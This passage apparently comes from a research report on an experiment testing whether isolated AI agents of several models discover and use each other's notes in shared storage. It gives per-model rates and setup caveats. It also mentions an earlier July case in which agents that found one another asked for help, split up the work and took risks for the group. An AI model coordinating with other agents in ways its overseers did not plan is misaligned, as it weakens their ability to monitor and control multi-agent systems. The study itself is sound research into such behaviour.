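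Other models differed widely. In the original version, Claude Haiku 4.5's agents read one another's notes in all 40 valid runs, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's agents never did in 100 runs. The Gemini agents could use another agent's work, since both gave the right answer in all 50 runs when the partner's result was already there, but in the original version they had never written their own results down.

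Abrahamsson and colleagues found no evidence that agents wrote notes for others to read. When told to check again, GPT-6 Astra's agents saved their results in all 50 runs, whether the notes were shared or private. In the original main experiment, 381 agents held half a problem and read another agent's note, but only 21 of them mentioned another party anywhere in their reasoning.

The exact rates are sensitive to the test setup. GPT-5.4's agents read each other's notes in all 50 of the original runs, but 49 of the 50 rebuilt runs were unusable because the model gave replies in the wrong format when accessed through a different service. The tasks also named the missing quantity, which gave each agent a cue about what to look for in the notes.

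This experiment helps explain how contact between isolated agents can begin. Agents that save their work in a shared place and look there again will use one another's results, even if they have no wish to cooperate and don't know that anyone else is there. The experiment doesn't explain why the agents in July, after finding each other, asked for help, divided up the work and took risks for the group. It also gives developers little reason to rely on unplanned coordination, since removing one short instruction reduced GPT-6 Astra's success from nearly every run to almost none.
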